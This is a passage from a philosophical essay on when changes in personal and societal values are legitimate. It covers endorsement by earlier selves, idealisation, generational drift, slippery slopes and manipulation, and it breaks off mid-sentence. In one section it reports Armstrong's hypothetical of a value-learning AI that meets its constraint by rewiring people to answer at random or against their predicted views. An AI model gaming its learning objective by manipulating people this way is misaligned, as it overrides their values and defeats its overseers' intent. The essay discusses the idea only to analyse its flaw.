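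Beck's argument creates a dilemma for anyone who gives the earlier self a veto. If the older man is the same person, he can change his mind, as people do. If he isn't, the younger man has no more right than a stranger to choose the older man's values. We may sympathize with the young Russian mostly because his ideals are generous. If a selfish young landowner feared becoming generous and made his wife promise to stop him, few people would admire her for keeping the estate from the peasants.

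Parfit himself gives a reason to limit what earlier selves can do. He compares future selves to future generations, since neither can vote on decisions that affect them. He imagines a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. Parfit thinks this is morally wrong, much as putting another person at risk would be. A young man who fixes his values for life could harm his older self in a similar way.

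An earlier self can also lack authority because she doesn't know what she is judging. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can't be judged beforehand. Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It may teach her what something is like when nothing else could, as a first taste of durian does. It may also change who she is, including what she values, and some experiences, such as having a child, can do both.

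This is a serious problem for informed approval, because the earlier self can't get the information she needs without going through the experience, and by then she may have new values. She can ask parents or read surveys. If she learns that nine parents in ten are glad they had children, she knows how she will probably feel, but Harman's examples show why that doesn't settle what she should think now about having children.

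Agnes Callard thinks a person can have a reason to acquire a value before she fully understands it. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, rather than for a good grade, which she already values. The student can't yet hear what is so good about the music, and may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests partly on something that appeals to her now and partly on a value she grasps only dimly. She knows this reason is defective and expects to understand it better once she has changed.

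So the student approves of the change, but she defers to her future self about why it is good. The test can therefore distinguish her change from Ruth's, since Ruth never aspired to love antique clocks. But a recruit to a cult may also sense that its members have found something she can't yet understand, and may expect to outgrow her doubts. Her approval looks the same as the student's. The difference probably lies in how the cult treats her doubts, which concerns the process of change, not her approval.

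### Weighing the selves

If neither self should decide alone, perhaps both should have a say. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, and he suggests that a person should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In a project description for the University of Bristol, he compares this approach to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels, where the most popular method is to take a weighted average.

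Suppose Daniel is deciding whether to adopt. His past and present selves both rate each option from 0 to 10. His future self rates the life he would be living, so the rating for adopting comes from Daniel as a father, and the rating for not adopting comes from Daniel as a childless man.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
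|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Stay childless | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Daniel should stay childless under the first set of weights, but he should adopt if he moves a tenth of the weight from his past self to his future self. A test that counted only his selves before the change would give no weight to the father he would become, so under that test he should stay childless.

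The answer therefore depends on the weights given to each self, as Pettigrew recognises. Parfit's view that it can be rational to care less about a future self when the connection to that self is weaker suggests one way to set them. Daniel might then give less weight to the father he would become, because fatherhood would change him so much. But this makes deeper changes harder to justify, even when they are for the better. Giving future selves a large weight can make bad changes too easy to justify. If a cult made its recruits blissfully happy with their new lives, their later selves could outweigh their earlier ones.

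The ratings are also hard to obtain. Pettigrew measures them with gambles, using John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method. Suppose the best outcome counts as 10 and the worst as 0. If Daniel is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5. The method places outcomes on one self's scale, but it doesn't show that a father's 9 is worth more than a young bachelor's 8. Randell adds that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. A climb without danger would be a different experience, and a teacher may be proud of still caring about her students because she could easily have become jaded. If so, the method can't measure the value of these experiences, because it compares gambles with certain outcomes.

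### Reflective endorsement

Perhaps what gives approval its authority is the reflection behind it and not the time at which it happens. Christine Korsgaard, who criticised Morris for ignoring what people ought to value, argues for a view of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. If the desire survives this scrutiny, they have a reason to act. Her argument continues in three steps:

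1. To decide which desires to endorse, a person needs some conception of herself that she values, such as being a mother or a citizen. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
2. She needs such identities because she is human, and human beings can't act without reasons.
3. So if she values any of them, she must also value her own humanity, and consistency requires her to value it in other people.

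Korsgaard also argues that we have to reflect on the particular case, and not just approve of a general disposition. She imagines a lawyer who finds that a dead client made a second will, which leaves his fortune to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer may agree that a general respect for wills does more good than harm, and still wonder why she shouldn't burn this one. Likewise, Ruth's earlier self might approve of becoming more relaxed in general without approving of every way she later relaxed.

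G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed in the same book, objects that a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour could endorse it on reflection. Korsgaard answers that the code does give him obligations, but that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he has to value humanity and would give the code up. Her answer depends on her third step, and many philosophers doubt that valuing one's own humanity commits anyone to valuing other people's. Without that step, a Mafioso who becomes merciful could fail the test because his earlier self would not endorse the change, however long he had reflected.

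Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a collective version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to give a very powerful AI a goal that wouldn't make its creators' values permanent. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew more.

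Few changes in values are as simple as Fred's mistake about the boxes. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley complains that Yudkowsky's definition is vague, and that nobody can tell whether the extrapolation would reach an answer or whether there would be only one. He adds that Yudkowsky apparently thought the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

### Which idealisation?

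The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) develops this kind of doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*. He questions the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He finds the view attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values without requiring moral facts. But there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values.

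Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She ought to value selfishness if her idealised self has read the book, and altruism if not. One can see the book as brainwashing or as a revelation, and she would call it a revelation if she had read it. The order in which she reads books might also matter, so that two versions of her who had read the same books would still disagree.

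To judge who is best at telling the time, we can look at a clock. But on the view that Carlsmith is examining, there is nothing comparable to check an idealised self against, because her attitudes are what make things valuable. He considers three other ways to pick the right idealisation:

- **Choose one that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, such as giving her all the facts.** A being who knew all the facts would need a mind so large that its wishes might make no sense to her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who would rather have strange patterns of light than a world of happy puppies, and can't explain why. Facts alone also don't settle how to weigh one final value against another.
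- **Let her present attitudes decide.** She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value. She may even prefer a method that stops her from learning anything uncomfortable.
- **Let her idealised attitudes decide.** This is circular, and a brainwashed person can endorse the process that brainwashed her.

Ruth's case has the same problem. When we made her less afraid and more sympathetic, she rejected her later indifference to waste. If we had made her less afraid but no more sympathetic, she might have welcomed it. Nothing about Ruth at twenty-five determines which of these two changes to her is the real improvement.

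A moral realist can choose between idealisations by preferring whichever is best at discovering the moral facts. But she then needs some independent idea of what those facts are, and the earlier self becomes one more means of finding them. Korsgaard argues instead that anyone who reflects has to value humanity, so all good reflection agrees at least on that.

People without either of these can hope that different idealisations converge. Carlsmith grants that they might, but nobody has shown it. He takes more seriously the reply that some disagreement doesn't matter. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald, and hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would devote his life to eating bricks. An investigator could likewise pass a change if the person would approve of it under nearly all reasonable idealisations, fail it if they would reject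 it under nearly all of them, and otherwise give no verdict. Ruth's relief from worrying about money would pass, and her indifference to waste would get no verdict. She would still have to decide which idealisations are reasonable, but people can often agree on what improves someone's judgement, such as a night's sleep, and what doesn't, such as a blow to the head.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealising in "little baby steps", with the self at each step approving the next. Ruth might not trust a version of herself with a brain the size of a galaxy, but she would probably trust herself after a month's holiday and a talk with someone who disagreed with her. That Ruth could then choose the next step. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable, although a long series of approved steps could still end somewhere she would hate. He concludes that idealised selves are advisers. When a friend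 was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith pointed out that the friend could refuse to follow that self. If that is right, an idealised self's approval can inform a decision about whether to change, but doesn't settle it.

### Earlier generations

When a whole society's values change, the people who held the old values are often dead. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose identity over time also consists of connections that come in degrees. He says it is true but trivial that modern Austria is just as much Austria as it was under the Habsburgs. If an old man can doubt that his youthful self has authority over him, modern Austrians have even more reason to doubt that the Habsburgs' subjects have authority over them.

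Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation's laws should not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after about 19 years, when most of the adults who could have voted for it would be dead. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe them something in return. This may be a reason to pay their debts or finish their canals, but it is a weaker reason to share their values.

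The views of an earlier generation can still be useful evidence. Its members lived before the change, so whatever led their grandchildren to approve of the new value can't have biased them. But investigators have to rely on the records that generation left, and most of those come from people who had the time and education to write. Even these writers may have hidden their opinions for fear of their neighbours.

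Suppose a village of couples like the Greek farmer and his wife later comes to value equality between husbands and wives. The earlier husbands would have objected. Their wives might have been delighted, or might have agreed with their husbands because nobody had ever suggested anything else. If only the husbands wrote anything down, the change would seem to fail the test, although half of the village may have wanted it.

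A majority vote might seem to settle such disagreements, but it can give contradictory answers. Imagine a town that keeps Sunday as a day of rest. Its people could keep this custom, relax it so that a few shops open, or drop it. Three equal groups rank these options differently:

- The churchgoers would rather keep the custom than relax it, and relax it than drop it.
- The workers want a few shops open. Failing that, they would rather drop the custom than keep it.
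- The small shopkeepers want to drop it. Failing that, they would rather keep it than see only their rivals open.

If the town later drops the custom, the change passes the test, because two of the three groups prefer dropping it to keeping it. But two would rather relax the custom than drop it, and two would rather keep it than relax it. So whether the earlier town "approved" of the change depends on which alternative the investigator compares it with. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, and it can arise even when the voters have reflected well.

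When people are divided, Yudkowsky's proposal favours caution by requiring less agreement to block an action than to approve one. That makes sense for an AI that could do irreversible harm, but as a test of past changes it would let the husbands block equality in the village. More reflection might bring husbands and wives closer together, especially where they disagree because of false beliefs. But the commenter who proposed small steps also notes that the early steps of idealising a group can change the balance of power within it. Wives who first learned how many other wives were unhappy might argue very differently from wives who first heard their husbands' reasons.

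The investigator would be more honest to give each group a separate verdict, as Nickel does for the sexual revolution. She can then report that the change passes for the wives and fails for the husbands. She might add that the wives' view should count for more, because they carried the sacks. Most people today would agree with her, but she can't have got that judgement from the earlier village, which was divided on this question.

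## Long sequences of endorsed changes

Suppose the husbands and wives in the village had agreed, and had all welcomed equality after careful thought. Their grandchildren might then make another change that everyone welcomed, and so might later generations. Dearnaley fears that such a series could lead somewhere terrible even if every change passed the test of endorsement, with most people supporting it and still approving of it on reflection. The people at the start would completely reject the values at the end, even if they understood them. He compares this with the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank, except that here nobody insists that the ship stay seaworthy, so it could end up as a Trojan horse. He thinks an AI that served people's wishes wouldn't prevent this, because at every step it would serve the wishes of the people alive at the time.

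The argument works because endorsement isn't transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl. "Lives within a mile of" isn't, since Ann and Carl may live a mile from Bob on opposite sides. Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the values of successive generations. Each generation judges the next change by its own values, so the standard changes as the values do. People who hold v₀ may endorse a change to v₁, and people who hold v₁ may endorse a change to v₂, but it doesn't follow that people who hold v₀ would endorse v₂, let alone v₅₀.

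Dearnaley also mentions the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap. The reasoning in the puzzle must contain a mistake, but a series of endorsed changes needn't, because each generation can be right that it approves of its own change and the founders can be right that they would reject the result.

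Valid reasoning, by contrast, is transitive. If Ruth's premises imply a conclusion, and that conclusion implies another, her premises imply both. So if each generation changed its values only by drawing valid conclusions from premises that everyone kept, the founders would be committed to the result, however strange they found it. They can reasonably reject it if some step changed the premises or the weight people gave them, or if the steps were only probable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrects, the chance of an error-free result falls to about half after 69 steps.

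### Looking for the wrong step

In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to be more altruistic and improves himself in stages. He comes to care equally about all sentient creatures, and later about all living things. By the seventh stage he also cares about objects and dislikes their destruction.

Readers of *Mahatma Armstrong* disagreed about where he went wrong. One blamed the first step, because getting several steps right without knowing what one was doing would be a strange coincidence. Another blamed the last step, because the others had at least had reasons behind them. A third imagined asking an AI to make him clever enough to state the rule Armstrong had broken, but realised he would first need a rule for which ways of becoming cleverer were safe.

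Other readers doubted that the founder's objection proves anything. Children who foresaw that they would come to care more about work and less about play might set out to solve "the problem of growing up". One reader pictured a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because he expects rights for women to come next. He predicts correctly, but the result he dreads is an improvement. So a founder's rejection of where a series of changes ends is evidence against it only if the founder was a good judge, and earlier selves were often poor judges.

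### How fast small steps add up

We can picture a society's values as an arrow in a space where each dimension stands for one concern, such as honesty or comfort. The arrow's direction shows the relative weight of each concern. We measure the agreement between two societies by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to lie in any direction, the share of choices on which the two societies disagree is the angle divided by 180 degrees.

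Suppose each generation turns the arrow by 5 degrees. Agreement between neighbouring generations is then about 0.996, and they disagree on fewer than 3 per cent of choices, so parents would find little to object to. If every generation turns the arrow the same way, agreement with the founders after n steps is the cosine of 5n degrees. After 12 steps it falls to a half, and the descendants disagree with the founders on a third of choices. After 18 steps it is zero, and the descendants choose as the founders would only half the time, as often as they would by chance.

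If each generation instead turns the arrow in a random direction, the new arrow is 0.9962 times the old one plus a sideways part that averages out to zero. Each step therefore multiplies the expected agreement with the founders by 0.9962. After n steps the expected agreement is 0.9962ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 182 steps.

| Steps | Agreement if all turn the same way | Expected agreement if directions are random |
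|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.87 |

At 25 years per generation, a steady trend of 12 steps takes 300 years, while the random walk that Dearnaley fears takes 182 equally small steps, or about 4,550 years. The random walk is much slower, but it would still be hard to reverse, because in a space with a billion dimensions almost every society would end up very close to the expected agreement.

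Nobody has measured how far a generation's values turn, and Dearnaley expects future technology to let people change their values much faster than generations replace one another. If each step took a year, a steady trend would reach a half in 12 years.

The model also treats all concerns alike. A society that gave up its objection to torture and kept everything else might still score 0.95 with its founders, even though they would be horrified. Whether people endorse a change also depends on more than its size. Callard's music student welcomes a large change in what she cares about, while a devout family may reject a tiny change in how it prays. The model also leaves out forces that might pull values back towards a centre, such as human biology or stable circumstances.

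### Gandhi and the pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a series of changes in which each step brings a benefit. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then they offer him the same amount to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He would still be a pacifist with 99 per cent of his old reluctance, and the money could save lives, so he accepts.

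If the offer is repeated, Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more, because he is sure that he would remain a pacifist at 95 per cent. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of the original's reluctance, and he thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a Gandhi 5 per cent more murderous than himself, the last one will kill people.

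Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but then he gives up money that could save lives, even though one pill would barely weaken his pacifism. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a fixed stopping point in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a stopping point a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whichever option stands out.

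Alexander uses the example of playing a computer game in the evening to explain why an arbitrary line can work. At midnight, ten more minutes of play always seem worth more to him than ten minutes of sleep, and the same is true at ten past. If he decides beforehand to stop at midnight, his choice is then between stopping and probably playing all night, rather than between stopping and playing for ten more minutes. Once he crosses the only line that stands out, he has no reason to expect to stop at a later one.

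The fence works only if the later Gandhi can't remove it. He will want to remove it and swear a new oath at 90 per cent. If Gandhi knows that he would break any oath, he should refuse the first pill, because taking it would lead him to take them all.

Alexander concludes that a slope is slippery when a policy also changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. Many policies don't have this effect. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and he thinks people there are content with the ban, perhaps because tradition has made this exception to free speech a new boundary.

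### What the remedies cost

The founding generation could keep a veto over every later change. In the arrow model, if the founders tolerated values up to 30 degrees from their own, their descendants could never move beyond that limit. But this is still value lock-in, within a narrow range, and it preserves the founders' mistakes as well as their wisdom. One reader of *Mahatma Armstrong* pointed out that if people could never acquire values they now find objectionable, a committed racist would stay one, even if better information and clearer thinking would have changed his mind.

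Another reader suggested softening the veto by simulating an argument between the person at the first stage and the person at the last, and accepting the change if the first is convinced. Someone replied that by the last stage, people might consider hypnosis an ordinary, efficient way to persuade someone. The two would need rules of argument that both accept, and they may not share any. A third proposal was to allow only two or three steps at first and let the improved self decide whether to allow more, but then the Gandhi at 95 per cent would make that decision, and he will want more steps.

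A society could instead require several earlier generations to approve each change. Suppose every generation accepts values up to 10 degrees from its own, and the last four must all agree. Values can then turn by no more than 10 degrees in any four generations, or 2.5 degrees per generation on average. A steady trend would take about 24 generations to reduce agreement with the founders to a half, instead of 12. The requirement limits only the rate of change, because the founders lose their say after four generations. It is also harder to apply than a direct limit on that rate, since most members of the earlier generations are dead and someone has to guess what they would have said.

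A direct limit on the rate of change works better against random drift than against a trend, though it stops neither. If each step is 2.5 degrees instead of 5, a trend takes twice as long to reach a half, but random drift takes four times as long, or about 728 steps. The limit also delays good changes as much as bad ones. If the values of people who rejected slavery lay 60 degrees from those of slaveholders, a limit of 2.5 degrees would have kept people enslaved for 24 generations. It would also make a society respond too slowly to a sudden epidemic or famine.

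Dearnaley notes that slowing a random walk only postpones the result, and that some force has to pull values back towards where they started. A weak pull can be enough. In the arrow model with very many dimensions, suppose people turn back towards the founders' values by 1 degree after each random step of 5 degrees. The first random step moves the arrow 5 degrees from its start, but later steps are mostly sideways and add less and less distance. At about 12 degrees, a random step adds only about 1 degree, which the pull cancels, so agreement stays near 0.98 indefinitely. Against a steady trend, the same pull only reduces each step from 5 degrees to 4, and agreement still falls to a half after 15 steps.

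Protecting a short list of values would leave people free to change everything else. Dearnaley wonders whether our descendants would always agree to keep a few abstract features of human life, but he doesn't say which. The list has to be abstract to suit conditions nobody can foresee, but abstract values can change in meaning while keeping their names. A commenter on Armstrong's example observed that "altruism" meant concern for others throughout, while who or what counted as "others" changed. A rule protecting altruism would therefore have allowed every step.

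Dearnaley says he would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars and different groups were changing in different directions, because each thing he would miss might then survive among at least some of our descendants. This would not require a veto or an agreed list. But it would not help people born into groups whose values changed for the worse, and he expects people to learn to alter themselves long before they settle other stars.

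### Changes that people can see coming

All of these remedies require someone to decide first how much change is too much. Another approach, which comes from work on beliefs, avoids this by asking whether people could have predicted the change. The blog post *Desire Reflection* explains Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which a person's beliefs today should fit what she thinks she will believe tomorrow. If Ruth knows that new evidence will rationally lead her to believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat, she knows that such evidence exists, so she should believe today that the Earth is flat. But if she expects to believe it because someone will hit her on the head, she shouldn't believe it today.

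Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states the principle in terms of averages. A person's probability for a claim A today should equal the probability she expects, on average, to give it later:

P(A today) = expected value of P(A later)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30 per cent chance she has a certain illness. She believes a medical test has a 25 per cent chance of raising her estimate to 90 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of lowering it to 10 per cent. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so she expects the test to change her estimate, but not to raise or lower it on average.

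The philosopher Brian Skyrms applied this idea to "black-box" learning, in which a person's probabilities change but nobody can say exactly what evidence changed them. Huttegger (2014), in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, derives the principle from the postulate that genuine learning can't lead someone to make foreseeably worse decisions than she could have made before. If Ruth knew that a lecture would lower her estimate to 10 per cent whatever the truth was, she could foresee that it would make her refuse treatment she now has good reason to want. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) proves a version of this result for finite probability spaces.

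This suits changes in values, because people can rarely list the evidence that ten years of marriage or work has given them. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that killing animals for food is wrong, and he is about to spend a year working in a slaughterhouse. If he expects the year to leave him at either 90 per cent or 30 per cent, with equal chances, the average is still 60, and the year could be a genuine lesson. But suppose everyone he knows who took the job started near 60 per cent and ended near 20, and he is sure the same will happen to him. There are two ways to explain this:

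- The workers learned something, perhaps that the animals suffer less than people think. Then Daniel already has evidence that there is something to learn, and he should lower his estimate to 20 per cent before he starts.
- The change wasn't learning. Perhaps people who kill animals all day can't bear to think it is wrong. Then Daniel should stay at 60 per cent, and he has a reason to avoid the job.

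If he thinks these are equally likely, he should move to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 per cent. It doesn't make sense in either case for him to stay at 60, take the job and trust whatever he thinks at the end of the year.

The same reasoning applies to a whole society's trends. Dearnaley thinks values across the world have moved in a fairly predictable direction since at least the Enlightenment, towards equality and concern for a wider range of beings. Someone who saw this trend in 1850 and believed that people were learning moral truths should have tried to adopt the predicted values at once. If she had good reason not to, she also had reason to doubt that the trend came from learning.

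In the arrow model, this test catches the steady trend, because anyone who knows which way the arrow is turning can predict the next step. It misses the random walk, because the expected change in direction at each step is zero. In *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong describes a similar gap for an AI that learns what is right from people's answers to questions. He requires that the AI can't expect its estimate to move in a particular direction. If two answers are equally likely, the AI could meet this requirement by building a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other. It could also meet it by predicting each person's answer and rewiring her to give the opposite.

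*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift from one set of probabilities to several possible later ones can be represented as a response to evidence if and only if a general form of the reflection principle holds. Random rewiring can meet that condition, so it can be represented as if the person had learned something. This helps explain why passing the test doesn't show that a change was learning, although failing it can show that it wasn't.

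### Where the analogy with belief breaks

Some claims are true at one of the two times and false at the other. A commenter on *Desire Reflection* describes a runner who faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. He knows that tomorrow he will believe the hurdles are easy to clear, but he shouldn't believe it today. Similarly, if Ruth knows that she will inherit money next year, she can predict that she will mind waste less then without having any reason to mind it less now. Before using the test, an investigator has to separate a change in V from a change in circumstances, which is often impossible. If Dearnaley is right that the long trend in values was mostly a useful response to new technology and trade, people in 1850 could have foreseen the trend and still been right to wait before changing their values.

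The principle also works less well for the strength of desires than for probabilities. Arntzenius proposes Desire Reflection, on which a person should find something as desirable now as she expects to find it later. Her tastes can still change, so she may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch. Otherwise she might pay ten cents today to order the banana and another ten tomorrow to switch back to the orange. Arntzenius admits that she could foresee this and decline to pay today, but he still finds the pattern worrying.

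*Desire Reflection* offers a counterexample to the idea that predictable regret is always a sign that something has gone wrong. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that has a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01 per cent chance of the prize. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later she learns whether she won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then be a dollar richer. She can be certain beforehand that she will wish she hadn't bought the ticket, and she is still right to buy it. It is therefore safer to apply the test to a person's probabilities for moral claims, as in Daniel's case, than to her wishes about what she did.

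The reason for deferring to a later self no longer applies when final values change. Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with the same beliefs and wants as we do, then learns something he isn't allowed to reveal. We should follow this friend's advice, and Arntzenius thinks we should treat a better-informed future self the same way. But this requires the friend to want what we want. If Gandhi at 40 per cent knows more about politics than the original Gandhi, the original can learn from him which protests work, but shouldn't take his advice about whether to kill someone.

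Applying the test to probabilities avoids this problem only if the probabilities are about some fact. A moral realist can say that Daniel is estimating the same fact before and after his slaughterhouse job. A subjectivist might say that his 60 per cent is the chance that he would object to killing animals after careful reflection. But the job may change what he would object to after reflection. In that case, 60 per cent could be a good estimate before the job and 20 per cent a good estimate after it, and the predictable shift would show neither a lesson to adopt now nor a failure to learn. The subjectivist could restore the test by having Daniel estimate, both before and after the job, whether his earlier self would have objected after reflection. The test would then show whether he had come to understand his old values better, but not whether he had good reason to replace them.

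## How the change came about

Daniel's year in the slaughterhouse might teach him something about animals or might only harden him, and an investigator can't tell which from his probabilities. She could look at what happened to him that year. If the foreman mocked anyone who hesitated, she will trust Daniel's new view less than if he spent his evenings reading about how animals feel pain. She can also check whether the new view corrects a mistake in the old one.

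### Ann and Beth

Philosophers often use a case that Alfred Mele published in 1995 to discuss whether a person's values are her own. Cyr retells a later version in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and does only as much teaching and research as she must. Their dean wants Beth to do more. Psychologists find out which values make Ann so industrious, and neuroscientists implant the same values in Beth, in the same order of priority, and erase any that compete with them. Beth becomes as devoted to her work as Ann, and each woman fully supports her way of life when she reflects on it.

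*Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes Harry Frankfurt's claim that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well enough with the rest of her mind, it doesn't matter how she came to have it. This implies that Beth is as responsible as Ann for acting on her values. But many people think the dean has made Beth's values less her own. Since the two women now have the same values and the same attitudes to them, any difference between them must lie in how they got those values.

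John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, tried to say what the difference is. He grants that nobody's values come from nowhere, so outside influence alone can't disqualify a value. Requiring a person's values to fit together doesn't help either, since someone could manipulate a whole life coherently. On his account, a desire (which for him includes a value) is a person's own if it meets three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes:

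1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman deliberately keeps the third condition weak. He requires that a person's beliefs not plainly contradict one another and that her preferences not run in a circle, as they would if she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. He doesn't require objectively good reasons for the desire, because then the test would no longer depend on what real people judge and decide.

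Ann presumably passes this test. She could have noticed herself becoming absorbed in her work, and she let it happen. Beth had no chance to resist, because the dean acted in secret, so we have to work out what she would have done if she had been watching. At the start she would surely have objected. Halfway through the procedure she would have had some of Ann's values and might have objected less, and by the end she would have been pleased. If the neuroscientists had begun by erasing her dislike of having her mind altered, she might have watched the rest calmly.

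Christman could answer that erasing this dislike inhibited Beth's reflection, so she fails the second condition. That seems right, but the new Beth reflects as well as Ann does, and has only lost a dislike she would have taken into account. It is simpler to put the question to Beth as she was before the procedure. Like the test of endorsement, this test relies on an earlier self's judgement, but here she judges the procedure, and she can object to it even if she has always wished she worked harder.

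Mele also notices that the third condition covers only the reflection through which the desire developed. Someone could have acquired an ambition sensibly at twenty and still hold it now, even though it plainly contradicts everything else she believes. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, proposes a criterion for legitimate change that relies less on what someone would have done. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes institutions' procedures, so even a bad mayor can be legitimate if the election was fair.

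Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. One is a different Daniel, not Ruth's brother. He falls asleep at a jazz concert, but his friend loves the music and he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, struggles at first, and eventually loves jazz too. (Callard would call this aspiration.) The other is Elsa, who joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love the music, and Elsa comes to love it as a result.

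Ammann thinks we should be able to object to what happened to Elsa without first deciding whether it is good to love jazz. She thinks the two cases differ in self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could slow it, stop it or change its course. The jazz listener could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but after that the cult exploited her psychological weaknesses to keep her from turning back.

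Self-determination comes in degrees. Ammann's third character, Finley, has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz either. The company that runs the algorithm profits when people keep watching, whether or not they would want to on reflection. Ammann gives no clear verdict on this case.

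An investigator can check much of this by finding out whether members could leave the cult, whether they kept their old friends, and what happened to people who asked questions. But to apply Christman's first condition, the investigator often has to guess how someone would have reacted to a process they never noticed.

The criterion rules out some changes that people might want. One reader of Ammann's essay compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Someone giving up heroin might want a clinic that won't let him leave for a month, because he will want to turn back. Ammann sees the appeal of such cases, and she accepts that her criterion would also forbid using a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through some sophisticated process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved. She would rather miss some improvements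 than permit the far worse things people could do to one another's values without such a rule.

### Upbringing

People don't direct the process that gives them their first values. Ruth's brother Daniel learned to hate waste from his parents when he was too young to think about it, and he could hardly have gone to live with another family. If a value is a person's own only when they examined it and could have stopped it from forming, almost none of the values people learn as small children are their own.

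Later reflection may not repair this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that if manipulation or oppression has shaped someone's desires, it may also have shaped her judgements about them. Checking these judgements against further judgements starts a regress. Christman's first condition includes what a person would have done if she had attended to the process, but a four-year-old can't attend to it in the way he means. We could imagine the adult Daniel watching his own childhood, but he hates waste, so he would approve. The Greek farmer's wife might likewise approve of the upbringing that shaped her values.

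A similar problem arises in the debate about free will. Some philosophers make what Cyr calls the manipulation argument. They argue that Beth isn't responsible for what she does with her new values, and that ordinary people don't differ from her in any relevant way if causes beyond their control determine everything they do. They conclude that nobody is responsible in such a world. Applied to values, the argument implies that if the only thing wrong with Beth's values is that someone else caused them, every child's values have the same defect. We must either accept that Beth's values are her own or find something the dean did that ordinary parents don't do.

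Mele finds the difference in what the manipulators destroy. On his account, someone is not responsible for an act if four things are true:

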